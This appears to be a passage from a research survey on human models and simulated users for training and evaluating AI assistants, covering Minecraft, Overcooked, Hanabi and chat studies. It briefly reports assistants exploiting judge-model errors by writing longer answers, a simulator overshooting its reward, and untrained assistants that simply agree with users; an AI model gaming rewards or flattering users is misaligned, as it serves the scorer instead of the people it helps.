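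Clones leave the assistant plenty to do, but they make too many mistakes and rarely finish a house. Their actions are therefore weaker evidence of the plan, and the assistant gets less practice with the late stages of building. The piKL models complete the whole house at a human pace and make many of the choices a person would. This combination probably explains their advantage better than predictive accuracy does, since the best clone predicted people's actions more accurately than any of the piKL models used to train assistants.

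### The test with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues recruited 16 people and gave each a different house, which none of the assistants had seen in training. Each person built their house once for practice, then four more times in varied order: alone, with the assistant trained with the piKL model fitted to all the data, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human player. The helpers could not see the plan, and participants did not know which kind of helper they had.

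The researchers trained the imitation-trained assistant with a procedure designed to resemble common methods for training language models. The assistant first learned to predict a builder's actions from 10,000 episodes generated by the best clone, with the plan removed. It then learned to copy the human helper from the original recordings. Even after a search over 540 combinations of training settings, the assistant saved its simulated partner only about 4 actions out of 245, whereas the piKL-trained assistant saved 66.

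People's ratings agreed with this. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7, the piKL-trained assistant at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. The 90% confidence intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 points either way, and those for the two AI assistants do not overlap. People also needed significantly fewer actions with the piKL-trained assistant than when working alone (p < .05, one-sided test).

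Participants were impressed that the assistant learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break others of the same kind. The human model could produce such corrections without having teaching as a goal, because removing a wrong block earns a point. An assistant that sees them often enough can learn that a broken block usually means similar blocks are wrong too.

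The study shows that an assistant trained with a simulated person can help real people, at least in this task. It provides much less evidence about which human model to use, because only one of the eight assistants worked with real people and the ranking of the other seven comes entirely from simulations. The imitation-trained assistant can't substitute for those seven, because it differed in its learning method as well as its data and had only nine episodes of human help to copy.

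### Misreading what the person wants

In Minecraft, the assistant learned from practice how a partner's actions relate to the plan. Many other methods use an explicit human model to infer a person's reward from their behavior, so an error in the model directly affects the estimate. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the model can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

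Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses between two options. If they pick the better one 99.9999% of the time, it must be worth 13.8 more than the other. If they pick it 99.9999999% of the time, it must be worth 20.7 more. The behavior in these two cases differs in about one choice in a million, yet the inferred difference in value is 50% larger in the second.

The error might not matter here, since the assistant would pick the same option for both people. It matters when the assistant uses the inferred value in a new decision, such as judging how much of something else the person would give up. Hong and Bhatia also identify conditions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so that better models lead to better inference.

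*Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with several kinds of bias, some of which made their goals easier to infer. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality hurt inference much more than the biases themselves did when the assistant knew about them. In one example, a shortsighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for them to notice. An assistant that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better, but it wouldn't conclude this if it knew the person was shortsighted.

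### People who act in order to teach

The human models in Minecraft leave out how people respond to being helped. Real people form expectations about an assistant and act on them, but the piKL models planned as though the assistant would do nothing, so they never left a wall for it to finish or placed a block just to show it the pattern.

*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) tested whether it helps to model people's beliefs about an AI's intentions. A person and an AI agent, each in their own environment, had to reach the same goal, out of two, within a time limit. In simulation, each agent did best with the human model it had trained with, so simulation could not show which model was right. In a study with 300 people, an agent trained with a model of human behavior did better than a self-play agent (p = .017), and an agent whose human model also included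 these beliefs did better still (p < .0001).

People who know that an assistant is watching may also choose actions that reveal their goal. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares literal people, who simply pursue the goal, with pedagogic people, who choose actions that will inform the assistant. A literal assistant assumes that the person is literal, and a pragmatic assistant assumes that the person is pedagogic.

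In their example, the assistant already knows that it may walk on the pavement, and watches a person to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either path, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose grass was equally likely to be allowed or forbidden beforehand, and the person takes the pavement. A literal assistant will put the probability that grass is forbidden at two-thirds. A pragmatic assistant will be certain that it is forbidden, and this certainty is unjustified if the person is literal.

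Milli and Dragan prove that it is safer to be literal when the assistant may be wrong about the person. In the notation J(person, assistant), the ranking in any cooperative game is

J(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ J(pedagogic, literal) ≥ J(literal, literal) ≥ J(literal, pragmatic).

A pragmatic assistant is a best response to a pedagogic person, so it does at least as well with that person as a literal assistant does. A literal assistant does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one. It is also a best response to a literal person, so it does at least as well with that person as a pragmatic assistant does. The last two comparisons imply that a literal assistant with a pedagogic person always does at least as well as a pragmatic assistant with a literal person.

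To see whether real people fit this ranking, Milli and Dragan used recordings of 60 people from an earlier experiment. Participants walked through grids with tiles in three colors, each of which was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, giving eight possible combinations. One condition rewarded people only for their own score. In the other, the teaching condition, they also earned the points of a learner who would watch their route and then walk through a different grid. People in the teaching condition often visited several safe colors or went over safe tiles repeatedly.

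As the theory predicts, a pragmatic assistant inferred the safe colors less accurately from people who were not teaching than a literal assistant did from people who were. Surprisingly, the pragmatic assistant also did slightly worse than the literal one with people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not significant. The pragmatic assistant did better with simulated teachers, so the problem was how real teachers differed from the model.

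One difference is that not everyone in the teaching condition taught. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. The pragmatic assistant was still more accurate in that simulation, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

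### Why a better predictor can be worse at inference

Making the model of how people teach more accurate does not always improve the assistant's inferences. Milli and Dragan tried a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models, which predicted people in the teaching condition much better than either model alone, but the pragmatic assistant inferred the safe colors no better with it. They also show that a more accurate predictor can make inference worse.

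In their example, people have either goal A or goal B. In nine observations, people with goal A take action 1 twice and action 2 once, and people with goal B take action 2 twice and action 3 four times. One model matches these frequencies exactly. A second model matches them for goal A but swaps the probabilities of actions 2 and 3 for goal B, so it predicts people's actions less accurately.

An assistant that considers both goals equally likely beforehand has to infer the goal from each action. Actions 1 and 3 reveal it under both models, so only action 2 matters. With the accurate model, action 2 has a probability of one-third under either goal, so the assistant learns nothing from it. With the inaccurate model, action 2 makes goal B twice as likely as goal A, and B is the correct goal in two of the three cases. The joint probability that the assistant gives to the correct goals in all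 three cases is therefore higher with the inaccurate model (4/27) than with the accurate one (1/8).

The example also depends on the assistant's mistaken assumption that the goals are equally common, when goal B accounts for six of the nine observations. The error in the human model happens to cancel this mistake out. If the assistant started with the right belief about how common each goal is, the accurate model would do just as well. The practical lesson still holds because real models are never exact. A model can have a low cross-entropy without giving the assistant any information about what people want, as with the Overcooked clone that predicted well by expecting people to wait.

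### The case for assuming that people teach

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* defends the pragmatic assistant on different grounds. A literal assistant can leave a person with no way to get what they want, even in a very simple task.

One block stands on top of another. The person places a third, then the assistant places a fourth. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

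Suppose the assistant's initial probability for the wide shape is 0.2, and the person places a block at the side. A literal person would always do this for the wide shape and half the time for the tall one. By Bayes' rule, a literal assistant raises the probability of the wide shape to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one-third. The tall shape still has the higher probability, so the assistant puts its block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the assistant rules out the wide shape. Someone who wants the wide shape therefore gets the tall one whatever they do. Assuming people are more rational doesn't help, because the side is an equally good first move for both shapes. The same thing happens whenever the initial probability of the wide shape is below one-third.

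A pragmatic assistant reasons that a person who wanted the tall shape would have started on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean the wide shape. Signaling this way takes the person no extra effort, since the tall shape is just as easy to finish after starting on top. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that when every goal has its own signal of this kind, one round of this reasoning is enough to find an optimal pair of policies.

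The example also shows what the assistant risks. If the initial probability of the wide shape is 0.2, and people do want it 20% of the time, the average scores are as follows.

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal assistant | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic assistant | 1.2 | 2.0 |

These scores fit Milli and Dragan's ranking. The pragmatic assistant loses points when a literal person who wants the tall shape happens to start at the side. It does better on average only if more than half of people teach.

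Averages don't show whether a person can control the outcome, which is the main concern of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. A person who knows how the pragmatic assistant interprets their actions can get either shape, but even someone who understands the literal assistant perfectly can't get the wide one. This is a good argument for the pragmatic assistant in tasks that people repeat, since they can learn the signals. It is weaker for a first meeting, and it applies only when the goals have separate signals that carry no penalty. The evidence for it is mathematical, and the people in the grid experiment did not teach as the theory predicts.

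### People who decline help

An assistant that can only make suggestions depends on the person to follow them. People may not follow good advice because they distrust it, misunderstand it or can't carry it out. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows that the best advice for someone who follows it perfectly can be worse than no advice for someone who doesn't.

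In one example, a person first chooses to go left or right. Left ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. The best plan is to go right twice. Without help, an inexperienced person goes left and earns 0.5, but would choose at random if they reached the second choice.

Suppose that the assistant always suggests going right, and that the person accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise does what they would have done alone. At the second choice, they earn 1 if they accept and 0 on average if they don't, so reaching it is worth α. The whole task is therefore worth

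(1 − α) × 0.5 + α × α.

This is more than 0.5 only if α is above one-half. At α = 0.25, the person earns about 0.44 on average, less than they would have earned alone, because the assistant persuades them to take a risky route and then can't help them complete it.

Dieckow and Murena solve this by treating the person's possible refusal as part of the environment. For each suggestion, the assistant averages the outcomes of the person accepting it and of them falling back on their own policy. It then plans in this modified environment, where suggesting left is the best first move if α is low. If the assistant knows the person's behavior exactly, this method never leaves them worse off than acting alone.

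When the assistant doesn't know α or the person's own policy, it can estimate both from the person's responses. If the person takes a different action from the one it suggested, they must have declined the suggestion, and their choice shows what they tend to do alone. If they take the suggested action, the evidence is less clear, because they might have chosen it anyway.

Dieckow and Murena tested this with simulated people who walked through a grid toward a target, drawn to some landmarks and repelled by others. Planning for the person's actual behavior earned more reward than suggesting the optimal route, especially when people rarely accepted advice. In a harder grid with strongly repellent areas, an assistant that had to estimate the person's behavior did about as well as one that knew it, when people accepted up to 30% of the advice.

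Performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often people would accept its advice. In the two-choice example, an assistant that overestimates α sends people toward a choice they can't handle. One that underestimates α leaves them with the 0.5 they would have earned alone. This does no harm, but it can miss a large gain, since a person with an α of 0.8 could have earned 0.74.

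The acceptance rate may also depend on the suggestion. A programmer might accept a small change to their code but reject a complete rewrite, even a better one, because it would take too long to check. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model the probability of acceptance as

σ(κ × (gain − ρ × difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

The gain is how much better the proposal is than what the person already has, by their own standards. The difficulty of evaluating the proposal grows with the size of the change. The parameter ρ is how much this difficulty deters the person, and κ is how consistently they decide.

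If κ = 1, ρ = 0.5, and a change of size d brings a gain of d but has a difficulty of d², the person accepts a change of size 1 with a probability of 62%, size 2 with 50% and size 3 with 18%. The average gains are 0.62, 1.00 and 0.55, so size 2 is the best proposal if the assistant has only one chance. An assistant that tried only to get its proposals accepted would choose size 1.

Under this model, a person may reject a proposal because they dislike it or because they couldn't judge it. An assistant that considers only the first reason will learn the wrong preferences, and may stop proposing something the person would have welcomed in smaller steps.

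Rejections can still be useful to an assistant that considers both. Zhu and colleagues calculate how much one response reveals about ρ. Responses to very small or very large changes reveal little, because difficulty hardly affects the decision about a tiny change and the person will almost certainly reject a huge one. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the most informative proposal is one that the person is more likely to reject than accept. In the example, its size is about 3.

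One planner looks two proposals ahead and accounts for what it would learn from each response. In simulations where good proposals were hard to evaluate, it did better than planners that ignored this difficulty or considered only the next response. The simulated users all followed the acceptance formula that the planner assumed, so the results do not show how it would do with people who decline for other reasons.

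## Simulated users for training language-model assistants

A model of a chat assistant's user has to write messages. Researchers call such a model a user simulator, and it is nearly always a language model itself.

Chat assistants need practice with users because people rarely explain everything they want at the start. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) paired 14 language models with simulated users who made vague requests. On average, the models identified the intended task from 15 candidates only 22% to 32% of the time, depending on the kind of task.

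### How the training works

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, train their assistants in four steps:

1. The simulator receives an intent, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely, which the assistant never sees. The intents are summaries of real conversations, written by another language model.
2. The simulator and the assistant take turns writing messages. They stop when the simulator outputs an end marker or after five exchanges, a limit that covers 91% of the real conversations.
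3. Two language models act as judges. Each reads the intent and the whole conversation and gives a score from 0 to 10. The average is the reward.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO makes the assistant's replies in high-scoring conversations more likely.

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task by subtracting the group's average score from each attempt's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If four conversations with the same intent score 5, 6, 6 and 9, the average is 6.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. The best conversation is 1.67 standard deviations above average and the worst is 1 below, so training makes the replies in the best one more likely and those in the worst one less likely.

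This is close to an assistance game in which the intent is the hidden goal θ and the simulator is the fixed human policy. The main difference is that the reward uses the judges' opinion instead of the user's, because a program can't measure the quality of a blog post the way it can count correct blocks in Minecraft. The assistant can therefore exploit errors in the judges as well as in the simulator, for instance by writing longer answers, which language-model judges tend to prefer.

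### Playing a user and imitating one

The usual simulator is an ordinary assistant model instructed to play a user, which requires no human data. The alternative is behavior cloning on chat logs, in which a model learns to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a model to imitate the users in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The model learned to predict each user message from the user's intent and the conversation so far, and to output an end marker where the real user had stopped. They trained it on 343,951 conversations. The larger version, UserLM-8b, has 8 billion parameters.

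UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4 on conversations from a different collection, compared with 36.3 for an assistant model of the same size that was told to play the user. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token (a word or part of a word), so 7.4 is roughly equivalent to choosing among seven equally likely tokens each time.

The table compares UserLM-8b with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing a user. Higher is better except in the second row.

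| Measure (%) | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variety of words in first messages | 74 | 95 | 94 |
| Words copied from the intent | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did (F1 score) | 1 | 64 | – |
| Likelihood of human authorship, according to an AI-text detector | 3 | 80 | 90 |
| Staying in the user's role | 39 | 94 | – |
| Keeping to the original request | 71 | 95 | – |

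In a test of whether a simulator stays in its role, the user asked a multiple-choice question and the assistant replied that it was unsure and would like the user to answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered its own question 61% of the time.

GPT-4o also did worse as the assistant when UserLM-8b simulated the user. In math and coding conversations, it scored 74.6% with a copy of itself as the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8b. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic, but they had no real users for comparison. Some of the drop may come from UserLM-8b's failings, since it conveyed less of the user's intent and often added demands that weren't part of it.

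Other evidence does show that role-playing models can make an assistant's job too easy. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same tool-using agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users and 82% to 84% of the time when leading assistant models played the users.

### Why a good assistant makes a poor user

A base model is a language model trained to predict text, much of it written by people. Post-training turns it into an assistant by rewarding complete, well-organized and cooperative answers. But real users often write as little as they can and leave out details until later. Simulated users also need to stick to their requests. When the assistant suggested a different topic, GPT-4o playing the user gave up its original request 29% of the time, compared with 5% for UserLM-8b.

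Post-training still affects a model after it has learned from human messages. Naous and colleagues found that user models predicted people better when they started from a base model than from an assistant. Among those that started from an assistant, the larger model predicted people worse, with a perplexity of 27.3 against 18.5 for the smaller one.

They conclude that better assistants make worse simulators, but their other results are mixed. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini at ending conversations, staying in its role and keeping to its request, but better on the other three measures in the table. The results support the weaker conclusion that making a model a better assistant doesn't reliably make it a better simulated user.

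Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found a similar effect across a much wider range of behavior. They assembled transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people, and measured how well language models predicted each response. Base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason, but they are growing. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction training rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models kept improving at predicting people.

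Post-training may make models overconfident, but that would not fully explain the problem, because Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models also name the right choice less often than base models. Overconfidence alone would worsen a model's cross-entropy without changing which choice it ranks first. For example, if 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, a model that gives A a probability of 99% has a cross-entropy of 1.39, compared with 0.61 for a model that gives the true proportions, but both rank A first. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the shortcuts and biases that base models pick up from human text.

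Most of these experiments involve simple responses, such as judging whether a word exists, so they are only indirect evidence about chat. They do suggest a remedy, which is to train models to match people's behavior. Centaur, a model trained further on human responses, predicted people better than its base model did on new kinds of task, by 0.28 standard deviations, so extra training doesn't have to make a model less human-like.

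### Changing only the simulator

None of this shows that a more realistic simulator produces a more helpful assistant. Suh and colleagues tested that directly by training several copies of one assistant with the same judges and algorithm, but with different simulators. All the simulators in the main comparison came from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- **A plain role-player** had instructions to act as a user, including to avoid too much detail.
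- **A role-player with real openings** started from a real user's first message and wrote the rest itself.
- **A role-player with personas** also received a randomly chosen description, such as being impatient.
- **A fine-tuned simulator** learned from the user messages in WildChat.

The fine-tuned simulator started from an assistant model. This keeps the comparison fair, but it may understate what fine-tuning can do if Naous and colleagues are right about base models.

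The researchers first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult WildChat requests kept out of training. The assistant writes the last reply in a conversation, and three new judge models check it against a list of about 11 requirements. The assistant whose reply meets more requirements wins the comparison. "Untrained" means the assistant before any training with a simulator.

| Simulator used in training | Requirements met (%) | Wins against the untrained assistant (%) | Losses to the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator (%) |
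| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 51.1 | – | 68.4 |
| Plain role-player | 53.6 | 55.4 | 63.9 |
| Role-player with real openings | 56.6 | 59.9 | 60.0 |
| Role-player with personas | 57.7 | 61.3 | 58.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5 | 68.4 | – |

The win rates have a margin of error of just under 3 points, so the fine-tuned simulator's lead over every role-player is much larger than chance would explain. However, WildBench somewhat favors this simulator, because the benchmark's requests come from the same collection of conversations that the simulator was trained to imitate.

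Personas worked better than plain role-playing, but the assistant trained with them was not clearly better than the one trained with real openings, winning 51.0% of comparisons. Any benefit from personas probably comes from variety, as with the populations of partners in Overcooked, rather than from closer imitation of particular people. Binz and colleagues found that telling a model a participant's age, education and similar facts barely changed how well it predicted that person's responses.

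The fine-tuned simulator's advantage also depended on the task. Compared with the plain role-player, it raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing. In mathematics and coding, the difference was not significant. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those fields depends mostly on the assistant's ability to solve the problem, which practice with users does little to change.

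A larger simulator clearly helped only if it had learned from people. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements. With the original persona role-player, the figure was 57.7%. Replacing its underlying model with a newer one gave 57.5% at 14 billion parameters and 59.2% at 32 billion. The assistant trained with the 32-billion role-player won 53.3% of comparisons against the one trained with the 14-billion version, slightly more than chance would explain, so size may help role-players a little.

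### Practicing with an easy partner

The researchers tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. They added another fine-tuned simulator, based on later WildChat conversations with different ChatGPT models. The table gives the judges' scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test partner | Untrained | Trained with plain role-player | With real openings | With personas | With fine-tuned simulator |
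| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| New fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

A plain role-player is so cooperative that every trained assistant does well with it. The assistant trained with the role-player gained 20 points when paired with it, but only 12 with either fine-tuned simulator. Self-play agents in Overcooked also did worse with partners unlike those they had trained with. Training with the fine-tuned simulator prepared an assistant for both kinds of partner.

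When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the assistant trained with real openings and role-played follow-ups also fell further behind the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator at each turn, whereas with a role-playing user the gap stayed about the same. An assistant trained with only tidy follow-up messages seems to handle one awkward message fairly well, but its errors then compound, as a clone's do.

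### The test with 283 people

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people online to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant chose a topic and worked with two unnamed assistants for at least five turns. At every turn they saw two replies side by side, chose the better one and continued from it. In total, participants made at least 450 of these choices for each pair of assistants.

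The assistant trained with the role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9), so the training had no detectable benefit. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3% of comparisons with the one trained with the role-player (53.4 to 61.1). Participants often described its replies as more personal and more attentive to what they said, although some found them too long or too literary.

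The study is good evidence that a simulator cloned from real users can improve an assistant for people. It is weaker evidence against role-playing in general, because it used the plain role-player, which did worst of the three on WildBench. An assistant trained with personas might also have beaten the untrained one.

The fine-tuned simulator had another advantage over the plain role-player, because only its training conversations opened with real users' messages. On WildBench, real openings alone account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the two assistants. The human study can't separate the benefit of real openings from that of realistic follow-ups.

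The participants also did only writing tasks, where WildBench had shown the largest differences. The assistants were small, with 3 billion parameters, and a much stronger assistant may already handle vague or awkward messages well and have less to gain.

### When a role-player was enough

An earlier study found that training with a role-player did help people. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an assistant with 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the user. They scored each of the assistant's possible replies by simulating the next few turns several times and averaging

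task success − min(c × length, 1) + interactivity.

Task success could be, for example, how closely a finished document matched a real article that the simulated user had in mind. The constant c sets the penalty for making the user read and write too much. A judge model rated interactivity. Looking ahead matters because a clarifying question brings no reward when the assistant asks it, and helps only if the answer leads to a better or shorter conversation.

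In a study of 201 people writing documents, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Participants reported that it asked useful questions, while assistants without this training tended to just agree with them.

The two studies don't really conflict, since the assistants learned from different rewards. An assistant needs a simulated user who answers sensibly to learn that asking about tone is worthwhile, and a cooperative role-player can do that. A role-player is less suited to teaching an assistant to cope with users who answer vaguely or change the subject. Wu and colleagues did not try other simulators, so a fine-tuned one might have worked even better.

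How much fine-tuning helps may also depend on the simulator's size. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with 4-billion-parameter simulators, starting every conversation with a real message. With an outside judge supplying the reward, training raised the share of WildBench's requirements that the assistant met from 28.8% to 39.8% with a role-player and to 40.6% with a fine-tuned simulator. The 0.8-point difference is about as large as the variation between repeated tests. Suh and colleagues, who used larger simulators and also started with real messages, found a difference of 4.9 points.

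The same study also tried a simulator that rates the assistant. Before each message, the simulator privately writes down what the user thinks of the assistant's last reply and scores the reply from 1 to 5. Users rarely state such opinions in their messages. In the training data, they criticized the assistant in about 14% of follow-up messages and praised it in about 1%. Training with the private ratings as the reward led to a score of 41.4%, compared with 41.1% for training with the same simulator and an outside judge, and took less than half the computation. The study did not test the trained assistants with people.

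### Rewarding a simulator for passing as a person

Fine-tuning by cross-entropy gives a simulator credit only for the exact words the user wrote, although the same person could have written many other things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward any reply that could pass for the user's. In their method, Turing-RL, a judge model sees a user's earlier messages, the real next message and a simulated one. It gives a score s from 1, if it is sure which message is real, to 7, if it is sure that the simulated message is the real one. The reward is

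(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

A score of 4, meaning the judge can't tell, earns 0.5, and any score from 5 to 7 earns 0.67. Without this cap, the simulator learned to write messages that looked more human to the judge than real ones.

The researchers asked 360 people to pick the real message from such pairs. A perfect imitation would fool them half the time. In chat, people mistook Turing-RL's message for the real one 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a simulator that had only imitated recorded messages. The imitation-only simulator was already at the level of guessing, so Turing-RL's higher score doesn't make it the better imitator. A score above 50% suggests that Turing-RL's messages looked more typical of the user than the user's own. On Reddit, Turing-RL's advantage over the imitation-only simulator was clearer (50% against 41%), but a simulator rewarded for matching the content of the real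 message did just as well (52%).

These tests score one message at a time. Over a whole conversation, a simulator can sound natural but leave out much of what it was supposed to ask for. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) therefore combines two rewards. One comes from a small classifier trained to tell real users from simulated ones, and the other is the share of the intent's sub-goals that the simulated user brings up.

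A single score is also little help in working out how to improve. A score of 0.6 could mean that a simulated user was too polite or too predictable. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have a judge explain what was wrong. Their model, Ditto, writes a first attempt, reads the criticism and writes a second attempt. GRPO then compares the first and second attempts together and trains Ditto to produce the better ones without seeing the criticism.

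Ditto has 8 billion parameters and averaged 0.73 over ten tests of human-like behavior, compared with 0.68 for the same model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on scores alone and 0.66 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4. On a test based on Naous and colleagues' work, the model scored 0.47 before training, 0.86 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.93 with verbal feedback, so most of the gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning. Verbal feedback slightly lowered performance on two other tests, playing characters from novels and imitating students' mistakes.

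A simulator that sounds like a user may still not pursue a user's goals. Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *What does it take to build a human-like user simulator?*, suggest also giving simulators human objectives, such as finishing with as little effort as possible. They cite piKL, which pursues a goal while staying close to a model trained to imitate people, as an example of how to do this. They also argue that a simulated user should not always know its preferences in advance, because people often discover what they care about only when they see the options.

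Wang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues evaluated their simulators but did not train assistants with them. Phan and colleagues did train assistants with their simulator, MIMESIS. They first trained MIMESIS on conversations in which users had also reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply, then on 13 kinds of difficult behavior, such as hiding a requirement or declining to answer a clarifying question. In eight environments, agents trained with MIMESIS did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine unfamiliar simulators. These tests did not include real people, and the improvements that people have noticed so far came from simpler simulators: the clone of WildChat users in Suh and colleagues' study and GPT-4o-mini playing a user in Wu and colleagues' study.

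## Testing assistants with human proxies and with real people

Researchers usually test an assistant with simulated people before real ones, and many studies use only simulated people. The main reason is cost. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) spent between $5 and $7 on each chat between a person and an assistant, but only about 10 cents on each simulated one. Simulated partners also don't get tired or change between experiments. But scores from simulated chats are useful only if real people would rank the assistants in roughly the same order.

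### The held-out clone

The standard test in Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues used in 2019, fits one clone to each half of the recordings. The assistant trains with one clone and is tested with the other, which serves as the human proxy. Testing with a second clone shows whether the assistant has only learned to exploit its training partner's errors.

The test can't catch errors that both clones share. Carroll and colleagues' two models learned from the same pool of games, with the same features and the same network design, so anything these leave out is missing from both. For example, neither model uses information from earlier steps. A person who keeps getting blocked in a corridor may switch to another route, but neither clone would switch for that reason, so the test can't show how the assistant would respond to such a change. Both clones also learned from data that excluded the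 weakest teams, so an assistant that fails with poor players could still score well.

The choice of proxy adds further uncertainty. Carroll and colleagues picked one proxy per kitchen by hand, so each kitchen's result depends on a single partner. Their error bars cover five training runs of the assistant and don't show how much the scores would change with another proxy.

Other researchers have since used the same proxies, so studies can be compared. Yu and colleagues retrained two older methods, fictitious co-play and the maximum-entropy pool, with carefully tuned settings. In Counter Circuit, where the best published score with the proxy had been about 55, the retrained methods averaged 94 and 110, respectively. When a new method beats an old published score, better tuning may therefore explain much of the gain.

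### What the Overcooked proxies miss

Yu and colleagues also checked how much of human play the cloned models cover. For each player in each game, they calculated the player's share of the onions the team put into pots and of the soups it delivered. They plotted these shares for the recorded people and the clones in three kitchens. The clones' games covered only part of the range of the human games, so some people divided the work in ways that the clones did not. Even if the shares had matched, that would not have proved that the clones play like people.

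The same researchers tested four assistants with both the proxies and real people. The table shows average scores when the assistant played the first cook. "Trajectory diversity" is a pool of partners chosen so that their games differ from one another.

| Assistant's training pool | Asymmetric Advantages: proxy | People | Coordination Ring: proxy | People | Counter Circuit: proxy | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
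| Fictitious co-play | 283 | 339 | 161 | 185 | 96 | 128 |
| Maximum entropy | 292 | 330 | 162 | 193 | 109 | 137 |
| Trajectory diversity | 289 | 329 | 151 | 185 | 60 | 113 |
| Hidden preferences | 300 | 336 | 160 | 186 | 107 | 158 |

The researchers slowed the assistants down for people and let the participants practice first, so only the assistants' order and relative gaps can be compared between proxies and people. In Counter Circuit, the hidden-preference and maximum-entropy assistants scored about the same with the proxy, but the hidden-preference assistant scored 21 points higher than the other with people. The trajectory-diversity assistant earned 55% of the maximum-entropy assistant's score with the proxy and 82% with people, so the proxy exaggerated its weakness. People may have worked around its habits, which a cloned proxy can't do. In the other two kitchens, the scores with people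 were too close to rank the assistants.

A more varied set of test partners may do better. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) generates partners with diverse behavior and compares the resulting ranking of five training methods with the ranking from human play. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. The correlation was 1.00 in one kitchen and 0.90 in another, where only second and third place were swapped. A random order of five methods would reach 0.90 or higher only about 4% of the time. This is encouraging, but it covers only two kitchens, and a rank correlation does not measure how large the gaps between methods are.

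### Hidden proxies for Hanabi

The Hanabi challenge from Dizdarević and colleagues improves on the Overcooked test in several ways. Its proxies learned from far more games, have a memory, and stay on a server where entrants can't train against them. The researchers checked them against human data in three ways:

- **Playing with clones.** Teams of a proxy and a plain clone scored much higher than teams of clones alone, which suggests that the proxies had kept the human conventions.
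- **Predicting actions.** The proxies' most likely action was the one a person had taken 63% of the time with two players, and 43% to 44% with three.
- **Overall style.** When a hint was available, people in two-player games gave one on 47% of turns, and the two proxies did so on 45% and 48%. The proxies also knew about as much as people did about the cards they played.

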